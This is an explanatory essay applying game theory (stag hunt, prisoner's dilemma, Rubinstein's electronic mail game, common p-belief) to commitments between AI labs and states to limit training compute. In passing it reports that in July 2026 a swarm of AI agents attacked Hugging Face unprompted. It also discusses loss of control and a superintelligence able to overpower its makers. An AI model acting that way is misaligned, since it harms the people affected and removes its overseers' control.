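# Common-knowledge commitments to limit AI training compute or capabilities, and how they could change an AI race

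## The AI race and the terms used to analyse it

An AI race is a contest in which developers hurry to build more capable AI models because their rivals are hurrying too. The competitors are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, with governments behind them, chiefly those of the United States and China. One proposal for slowing the race is for each competitor to commit to a limit on training compute or model capabilities, provided that the others accept it too.

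Many of the people who would have to keep such a commitment say they want one. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as saying at Davos in January 2026 that they favoured a pause if everyone else paused too. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier (the most capable current models) verifiably did the same. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how far AI may get ahead of people.

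They have kept going anyway. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). At the start of December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay on the subject as "no new laws, no real enforcement". OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, but each company slowed only its own work. OpenAI reports that its pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and says it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs hold to comparable standards.

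### Who races, and for what

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Because these gaps are small, he called a six-week delay "very substantial".

AI companies are racing for fairly ordinary commercial rewards. Karpf (2026) names market share and investors' cash in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reading of Amodei's plan. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the Associated Press reporters Huamani and Chan (2026) point to the record-breaking share offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI may be heading for, though OpenAI has said it will not go public this year. Companies that hold back risk losing these rewards. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours,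 Luisa Rodriguez explains that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer.

The prize for governments is larger and vaguer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND Corporation researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), studies a race to AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first could plausibly gain influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Each side also fears what the other would do with a lead. Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls halting it infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must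 not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". China has voiced concern that the American calls to slow down are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's plan calls for coordinating with China while continuing to control exports of advanced chips to it.

The race between AI companies overlaps with the race between countries, which complicates any truce. American labs could agree among themselves and still face competition from Chinese developers half a year behind them.

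An AI race could also cause harms that the winner would share with the losers. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays by Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei changed his mind about pace because AI had begun to speed up the work of building the next AI, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Abraham and colleagues add new weapons of mass destruction and instability between great powers to the list. A company that slows down alone is still exposed to all of these harms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of a disaster depends only on the most advanced technology that anyone has, so the risk remains if one firm stops but its rival continues.

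### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip.)

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for each parameter and each token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

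6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips about 17 days.

That arithmetic largely explains why compute became what agreements propose to limit. It is a single number that two parties can write into a text. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. A very large total also requires many chips, which somebody has to buy, house and power. Compute also affects the pace of the race. Anthropic describes large-scale research progress as depending mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. The company expects that if AI systems ever build their own successors without human help, the pace will depend entirely on how much compute is available or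 how quickly those systems find more efficient methods.

Compute is still hard to police. Anthropic also warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. Not everyone wants a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the training compute of any single model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds.

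### Two games

Game theory describes a situation like this by who chooses, what each can choose, and how good each result is for each of them, expressed as a number called a payoff. Here two developers, A and B, can each stop (hold its models at their present level) or race. The payoffs below are an illustration, not an estimate, and only their order and rough spacing matter. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

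| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers stop, they keep the business they have and the danger stops growing, which is worth 4 to each. If both race, neither pulls ahead and both live with the danger, which is worth 2 to each. A developer that stops while its rival races gets 0, because it loses its position and still lives with the danger. The one that races alone gets 3, because it gains a lead but runs a risk it would rather avoid.

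If A expects B to stop, A gets 4 by stopping and 3 by racing, so A stops. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by stopping and 2 by racing, so A races. The same is true for B. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The table has two, one where both stop and one where both race, leaving aside equilibria in which a party picks between its options at random. A game of this shape is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt that the others will hold their posts.

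Now change one number. Let racing against a rival that has stopped bring 5 instead of 3.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B stops (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. Racing is the only equilibrium left. This game is called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at RAND, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the game easier to understand for an audience of psychologists.

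In formal work, which of the two games describes the AI race depends on how large the danger is relative to the prize. Journalists tend to call it a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Abraham and colleagues find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived costs are larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar split for firms. While risk is low relative to the profits from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, a problem they describe as "coordination, not competition".

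The labs' statements fit both games. A developer that would stop once the others had stopped is in a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better to race. Anthropic's June offer, taken at face value, therefore implies a 3 in the table for racing while others stop. But the same essay calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, which sounds more like a 5. Perhaps both are right. A developer that races openly will soon have its rival racing again, so its lead will be short and worth little, but a lead gained in secret may last.

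### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

In the stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so B's choice also depends on what B thinks A expects B to do. The everyday word "know" is too imprecise to describe these expectations about expectations.

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, even if they don't know that the others know it. For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo are at dinner, and all three have sauce on their chins. Nobody can see their own chin, and nobody mentions anyone else's. Each of them sees two messy faces, so it is mutual knowledge that somebody at the table is messy. Ana also knows that Ben knows this, because he can see Cleo's chin. But Ana can't be sure that Ben knows that Cleo knows, because Ana's own chin might be clean. If it were, Ben would think that his might be clean too, and that Cleo might therefore be looking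 at two clean faces.

Then the cook comes in and says, "Somebody here is messy." Each of them already knew this. But now all three have heard it together and seen one another hear it, so Ana knows that Ben knows that Cleo knows, and so on without end, which makes it common knowledge. This depends on the cook's honesty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out about a similar puzzle, because the solution requires the announcement to produce common knowledge and not merely common belief. According to the encyclopedia's *Common Knowledge* entry, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969), and Robert Aumann gave an independent definition in 1976.

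People now use the term in the AI debate, but they apply it to different facts. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries design such mechanisms based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge of the risks would be useful because it could assure both sides that they are in a stag hunt, but it would not get them out of the bad equilibrium. Even if A and B read the first table together, they can still race because each expects the other to, since they lack common knowledge of what the other will do.

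### Intentions, statements and commitments

An intention is a plan in somebody's head or in a company's internal documents, where a rival can't see it. A statement makes the intention public. It can create common knowledge that the company said it would stop, but not that it will. A developer that means to race also gains if its rival stops, getting 3 instead of 2 in the stag hunt and 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. It therefore has good reason to make the same statement as a developer that means to stop.

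Critics read Anthropic's June offer this way. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the company of issuing dire warnings and then racing ahead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought it wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take", as Outlook Business' *anthropic says ai can build itself asks rivals to slow down* reports. They may be wrong about the company's motive, which its words alone can't prove or disprove.

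A commitment is a promise with a penalty for breaking it or a way for others to see that it has been broken. The penalty might be a fine, a lost contract or a rival's return to racing, and an inspector might reveal the breach. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments and would report incidents. This makes a breach easier to see, but it does not oblige Anthropic to train more slowly. The six-week delay to its next model is a real slowdown, but the company has not promised to maintain it. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so a rival considering matching the delay could not count on it lasting beyond January.

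## When a commitment can change what rivals choose

### Assurance and penalties

In the stag hunt, each developer gets 4 if both stop, 3 if it races alone, and 2 if both race, so each races only because it expects the other to. If each makes a believable promise to stop, those expectations change, and the pair can move from the equilibrium where both race to the one where both stop. The promises don't strictly need a penalty behind them, because a developer that expects the other to stop gains nothing by breaking its word.

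The prisoner's dilemma is harder. If A is sure that B will stop, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by stopping, so B's promise merely tells A that the coast is clear. Here a commitment has to change the payoffs. Suppose that both developers have promised to stop, that inspectors catch a breach with probability p, and that a developer they catch pays a penalty F. Breaking the promise is then worth 5 − pF on average, and keeping it is worth 4. The penalty deters a breach when

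5 − pF < 4, or pF > 1.

F must be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten.

B's return to racing can serve as the penalty in place of a fine. If B detects the violation early and starts racing again, A's payoff falls from 5 to 2, so a detection probability above one third is enough to deter A. Late detection is a weaker deterrent because A has already made most of its gain.

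Even a good penalty solves only part of the problem. A penalty that lowers the average value of a breach from 5 to 3 makes the payoffs exactly those of the stag hunt, in which both sides may still race out of mistrust. Getting A to stop while B races would take a further penalty of more than 2, and few developers would agree to be penalized for responding to someone else's breach.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that governments could bind themselves with penalties, because no realistic penalty would outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They are more hopeful about verification, which lets each side see that the other is holding back but doesn't change the payoffs. Verification is enough if the race is already a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, it helps only if each side can detect a breach early enough to respond.

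### How dangerous AI has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, works out where one game turns into the other. Two sides decide whether to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the loser gets −W. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides suffer a catastrophe worth −D. A side that races alone is sure to win. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so W and −W cancel out on average. If neither races, both get 0.

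With W = 1 and D = 9, A's payoffs at two levels of risk are:

| | Formula | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A races, B stops** | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| **Both race** | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| **A stops, B races** | −(1 − q)W − qD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent, A does better by racing whatever B does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, A does better by stopping if B stops, and the game is a stag hunt. The change comes where stopping together starts to beat racing alone:

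0 > (1 − q)W − qD, which gives q > W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 percent.

But if B races, A still does better by racing too, by a margin of (1 − q)W, unless catastrophe is certain. So even a developer that greatly fears its own technology needs credible assurance that its rival will stop before it stops itself.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written earlier in 2026 that deterrence can't work for AI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model the threshold reaches 50 percent only if D is no larger than W, meaning that losing everything is no worse than winning is good. Most people would put D much higher, which lowers the threshold. But when q is small, deterrence works only if D is very large. To be deterred, someone who thinks the risk is 5 percent must think catastrophe is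 more than 19 times as bad as winning is good, and someone who thinks it is 1 percent must think it more than 99 times as bad.

How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the model's threshold, because the threshold compares A's payoff from stopping together with its payoff from racing alone, and A doesn't lose the race in either case. The fear of losing affects how much trust A needs before it stops, but it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, both sides would rather race together than stop together when the risk is very low, so neither has a reason to agree to stop. A side that is favoured to win may have this preference even when its rival doesn't.

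A more doubtful assumption is that q stays the same whether one side races or both do. Much of the danger in a race comes from hurry, and a developer whose rivals have stopped has less reason to hurry. Cheating on an agreement that rivals reliably keep would therefore be a little safer than racing against them. The threshold applies to the risk of racing alone. Suppose, with D still at nine times W, that the risk is 12 percent when both race and 8 percent when only one does. The lone racer gets 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20, which is better than 0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma even though 12 percent is above the threshold.

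Readers of the post raised a different problem, that W might be enormous. Someone who cares about the fate of the whole reachable universe could consider winning as good as catastrophe is bad. A leader with more ordinary concerns might hope that superintelligence will arrive in time to save him from dying of old age. The author replied that government decision-makers don't think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might well do so.

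### When the two sides disagree

Developers act on their beliefs about q, W and D rather than the true values. Suppose A puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent and B puts it at 5 percent, and both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A would stop if B did, but B races whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too. The less worried side therefore decides the outcome, so an agreement has to either penalise that side for racing or change that side's beliefs.

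According to the post, most leaders of Western labs take the danger seriously enough for cooperation to be possible. Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "definitely non-zero". These last two statements seem too weak to support the post's conclusion, since they would also be true if the risk were 1 percent. Xi Jinping also mentioned loss of control in a recent speech, though according to the post an outsider can't easily tell what he meant.

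The temptation to cheat may also be uneven. The think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because American courts would hold the United States to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure China did not comply. It cites Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as precedents. If NIPP is right, racing alone is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, and only China's promise needs a penalty to back it.

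*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) models a race between sides that can differ in strength. A side that pauses works on safety and may still win later, while a side that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to each side. When the sides are equal and there is little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a rival that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 82 percent. The paper's formulas imply that this is worth the risk only if C is below about 1.6. Above that, the best reply to a pause is to pause, but the best reply to a racer is still to race until C passes about 8.9. Between those two values, equal sides are in a stag hunt, in which each does best by matching the other.

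Suppose that one side would win nine times out of ten if both behaved alike. By the same formulas, once C exceeds about 1, the leader does best to pause even if the other side races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because a cautious leader gives it a chance it wouldn't otherwise have. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between those two values "Subversion". In it, a promise by the leader to pause doesn't stop the laggard from racing and may even encourage it. This is relevant to the United States and China because the labs offering to slow down are mostly the ones in front.

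Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising. Their evidence is open letters, polls, new safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But the polls they call national are American, and American opinion is a poor guide to how high China's leaders think C is. They also give both sides the same C in their model and leave differing beliefs to future work.

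### Two models from RAND

In the 2025 model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk, with no option to stop. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. The first country to develop it receives a payoff of V₁, and the second receives V₂ from adopting what the first built. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

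A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c,

and a stag hunt when c is the larger. For example, let V₁ be 100, V₂ be 40 and x be 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 60 = 18 before the cost, and a country's payoffs are:

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 70 | 70 |
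| **It accelerates alone** | 78 | 58 |
| **Both accelerate** | 60 | 40 |
| **It keeps to the baseline alone** | 42 | 22 |

Greater danger can turn the game in the first column into the second kind, and so can making second place more attractive. With c still at 10, raising V₂ from 40 to 70 cuts the gain from accelerating to 9, which is less than c, so the dilemma disappears. A commitment to share the benefits of AGI might therefore be as effective as a commitment to limit compute, if rivals believed it.

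Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning a return from AI in each round. If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, a prisoner's dilemma disappears only when keeping to the baseline earns sufficiently more before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. Cooperation is easier if countries can react to each other's choices. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, and after that both accelerate permanently.

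This example uses the first column again. Each round without AGI brings a country 5 if both keep to the baseline, 3 if both accelerate and 8 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any round, keeping the truce is worth 90 in total and breaking it is worth 79.6. If the chance is 80 percent, keeping it is worth 71.25 and breaking it 76.15. The truce fails once the chance passes about 52 percent, because too few rounds are likely to remain for punishing a country that breaks it.

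This suggests that a truce is easier to keep early on. But Abraham and colleagues hold the chance of AGI constant, and it may well rise as the technology improves. If both countries can foresee a round in which the truce will break, the threat of ending it is a weaker deterrent in the round before. The truce could then break in that round too and, by the same reasoning, in earlier ones. The threat also deters neither country if neither can tell that the other has accelerated.

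RAND's second model, in Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. It starts with a one-shot game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play therefore doesn't reliably help, since it can support a truce in the 2025 model but intensifies competition in this one. Conditions for cooperation, in the form of an agreement against proliferation, appear only when Root includes the existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay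 for the RAND centre that produced the 2025 model, Mazarr recommends that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

### Whether breakout is too tempting

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that hoping for a safety treaty is "fanciful" because of the military value of superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 dead and killed tens of thousands. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a few months might be enough. Governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also understand this, so the temptation grows with the fear. In the threshold, W rises along with D, and the ratio between them may not change.

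Another problem is breakout, in which a party secretly advances after promising not to. Aschenbrenner expects each side to be tempted to break out and to fear that the other will do so first, which would make any agreement in a close race "extremely unstable". Ash adds that a country can't retaliate against a finished superintelligence by starting to build its own. If so, detecting a breakout after the superintelligence is finished is as bad as never detecting it, and the penalty F falls to zero.

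Aschenbrenner wants democracies to build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and use the rest to impose safety rules on everyone else. He says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead could be decisive. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Trying to widen it also gives China a reason to speed up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning the race would be so decisive. AI may improve in steps too small to let the leader dominate a rival one step behind. The rival could also attack the leader's data centre before the work is finished, or steal its model, since no major lab can yet keep out a determined state. Even a superintelligence might not be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the think tank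 IAPS, notes that nuclear command systems can be kept off outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for stopping together, 2 for racing together and 0 for stopping alone. They lower the payoff for racing together to 1 because of the dangers, and for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, since a side that races does just as well as one that stops if its rival stops, and better if its rival races. The first change doesn't affect either side's choice, because 1 is still more than 0. The second creates the tie, which means both sides could stop, but the slightest doubt about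 the other would make racing the better choice again. Their argument supports a lower payoff for racing alone, because the dangers they describe would threaten a lone racer too. If that payoff fell below 3, the game would be a stag hunt.

They also point out that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that governments were not yet in a true race to AGI when they wrote. It has since become harder to argue that no such race exists, at least among companies. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

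Katzke and Futerman grant Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but argue that this makes racing worse. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have reason to strike before its rival finished building it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A sudden leap in capability would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. So whatever raises W also raises q and D. This partly answers the worry about a lone racer, because a sudden leap is hard to control even without a rival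 close behind.

They call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In the version of their payoffs that fits their text, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They don't claim that fear is enough to stop a race. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival goes ahead. An agreement would have to reduce the 20 percent chance to below 10 percent to change that decision.

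Katzke and Futerman think verification could do this, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and no economy would yet depend on it. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the leading AI companies sell the models they train. From the outside, the training run that leads to superintelligence might look like the one for next year's product.

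## Why each side must know that the other knows

### The belief a side needs

In the stag hunt, each developer gets 4 if both stop, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it stops alone. Suppose A believes that B will stop with probability r. Stopping is then worth 4r to A on average, and racing is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), which comes to 2 + r. A does better by stopping when

4r > 2 + r, or r > 2/3.

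A therefore holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. If A puts the chance at 60 percent, it races, even though it thinks B will probably hold back.

B needs the same assurance about A, so B has to estimate what A believes. For example, A's intelligence service might report with 95 percent confidence that B means to stop. B doesn't know what the service found, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A has a reassuring report. B expects A to race without one, so B thinks A is at most 60 percent likely to stop, and decides to race after all. If A can work this out, it can no longer rely on the report, because B's intention depended on what B thought A knew.

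### The electronic mail game

The two sides may not be able to fix this by exchanging more messages, as Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. His example is closely related to an older puzzle about two generals who can win only by attacking together, but the enemy may capture the messengers they send each other. In an AI race, the two developers are in the generals' position.

The danger from AI is either high or low, with equal probability. The payoffs are those of the stag hunt if it is high and the prisoner's dilemma if it is low. Only A learns which it is. If the danger is high, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 0.1 probability of going missing, so on average nine arrive. Each side then sees how many messages it has received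 and decides whether to stop.

If the danger is low, A races. If B receives no message, either the danger is low (probability 0.5), or it is high and A's message was lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). B therefore puts the chance of low danger at 0.5/0.55, or about 91 percent. B is nearly certain that A is racing, so B races too.

Next, suppose that the danger is high but A has heard no reply. Its own message may have gone missing, with probability 0.1, or B's reply may have, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A therefore thinks its own message went missing with probability

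0.1 / 0.19 = 1/1.9, or about 53 percent.

In that case B has received nothing and is racing. A can be at most 47 percent sure that B will stop, which is less than two thirds, so A races even though it knows that the danger is high.

The same calculation applies to every later message. Suppose a side races if it sent message k and never got an answer. If the sender of message k + 1 also gets no answer, it thinks there is a 53 percent chance that its message went missing. In that case, the rival is still waiting for an answer to message k and will race. Given that chance, the sender of message k + 1 races too. The sender of message 1 races if it gets no answer, so the same is true of the sender of every later message. Every exchange ends with both sides waiting for an answer, so neither ever stops racing.

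After ten messages, both sides know that the danger is high, each knows that the other knows, and so on for several more layers, but they still act as they would if no message had arrived.

More reliable messages don't help. If only one in a thousand goes missing, the 53 percent falls to just over 50 percent, because a side that hears nothing still has two possible explanations, and the loss of its own message is always slightly more likely. It also doesn't help if both sides start out 95 percent sure that the danger is high. If B then receives nothing, it can be at most 65.5 percent sure that A will stop, which is just short of two thirds.

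One objection is that nobody reasons like this. A person who had received six confirmations would probably stop, and a rival who expected this could safely stop too. The proof holds only if each side is certain that the other will follow the argument through every step. A government with many analysts might follow it further than an ordinary person would, and so be less willing to stop.

Another solution is to make the decision earlier. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, attribute the failure partly to each side choosing only after the messages have ended. Suppose A and B could instead bind themselves in advance, A to stop whenever the danger is high and B to stop whenever it receives a message. Both would then stop in 90 percent of the dangerous cases. Across all dangerous cases, A would average 3.6 and B 3.9, compared with 2 each when they race.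 But A would want to break its promise whenever it heard no reply, so something would have to hold A to it.

Developers may face the same problem without sending any messages. Morris and Shin report that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found it in a game where each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. AI companies that each run their own tests for dangerous capabilities are in roughly this position. Suppose every company plans to stop if its own estimate of the danger exceeds some level. A company whose estimate is just above that level must assume that its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be above or below it. The company is then only about 50 percent sure that its rival will stop, so it races, and the level at which companies stop gradually rises. Rivals therefore have a reason to share their test results, even if each already trusts its own.

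The unravelling happens because a side needs to be more than half sure of its rival. If the payoff for racing alone were 1 instead of 3, the threshold would fall from two thirds to 40 percent, and A's 47 percent would be enough. Keeping that payoff at 3 but raising the payoff for stopping alone from 0 to 1.5 would lower the threshold to one third. So a fairly small penalty for racing alone, or some compensation for a side that stops alone, could make a truce much less sensitive to poor communication.

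### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) develops a weaker standard than common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if each side is at least p sure of it, at least p sure that the others are too, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is effectively common knowledge. In the stag hunt, two sides that are certain of the danger and doubt only each other can still cooperate with any p above two thirds.

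The electronic mail game doesn't meet this standard, but a simpler game does. In it, A sends B a single message that has a 90 percent chance of arriving, and B can't reply. A therefore learns nothing from silence and remains 90 percent sure that B got the message. If B plans to stop when it gets the message, A does best to stop. B knows that A sends the message only when the danger is high and A is stopping, so if B gets the message, it does best to stop too.

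Morris and Shin show that once this single message arrives, the high danger is common 0.9-belief. With endless confirmations, it is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many arrive. Each confirmation adds a layer of knowledge, but one side is always waiting for a reply that hasn't come. The single message allows both sides to stop but doesn't guarantee that they will, since each will still race if it expects the other to.

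### Public signings and joint reports

An event creates common p-belief if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. Nobody has to think through an endless series of beliefs. A public signing is such an event, because each leader sees the other sign and sees the other watching. Neither has to send a confirmation afterwards, so neither has to worry about one failing to arrive.

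A private assurance is less dependable. In the example above, one private message was enough because B could not answer it. Real diplomats can, so the lack of an answer becomes worrying. The recipient may also wonder how widely the assurance is known within the other government, or whether the person who gave it had the authority. Doubt at any level can make the arrangement fail. For example, if A is sure of B but thinks B is only 60 percent sure of A, A should expect B to race.

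A signing doesn't show that either side has stopped. Each may learn what the other is doing from satellite photographs or spies, but neither knows how good the other's information is. B had the same problem with A's intelligence report. A joint inspection report gives both sides the same finding at the same time, however the inspectors arrive at it.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) studies a similar arrangement, in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. The players can then coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding choice if messages fail rarely enough. In the stag hunt, suppose inspectors send each side its own copy of a report, and each copy has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. A side that receives its copy is 90 percent sure that the other has received one too, so it can stop. Both sides receive the report 81 percent of the time.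 The arrangement would still work if almost a third of the copies were lost, as long as neither side waited for the other to confirm receipt.

A public agreement can also set a date. Morris and Shin describe two generals whose messages always arrive, either at once or after a short delay. They have no synchronised clocks, and neither wants to move first. Each waits until it can be sure that the other has moved, so neither ever moves. Two developers that each agreed to shut down "once the other has begun" could get stuck in the same way. A date and time written into the agreement gives both a shared time to act, so neither has to wait for the other.

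### More than two parties, and more than two choices

Because the AI race has more than two competitors, a developer needs more confidence that each rival will stop. Suppose a developer has five rivals and its payoff from stopping depends on all five stopping. Being 90 percent sure of each isn't enough, because if their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is only 59 percent. The developer would have to be more than 92 percent sure of each.

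*Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A series of two-way summits could therefore leave doubts that a single meeting of all the parties would remove. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game*, finds that extra confirmations make joint action less likely between two players but can make it more likely among several, because the players may settle on acting after only a few of the available confirmations.

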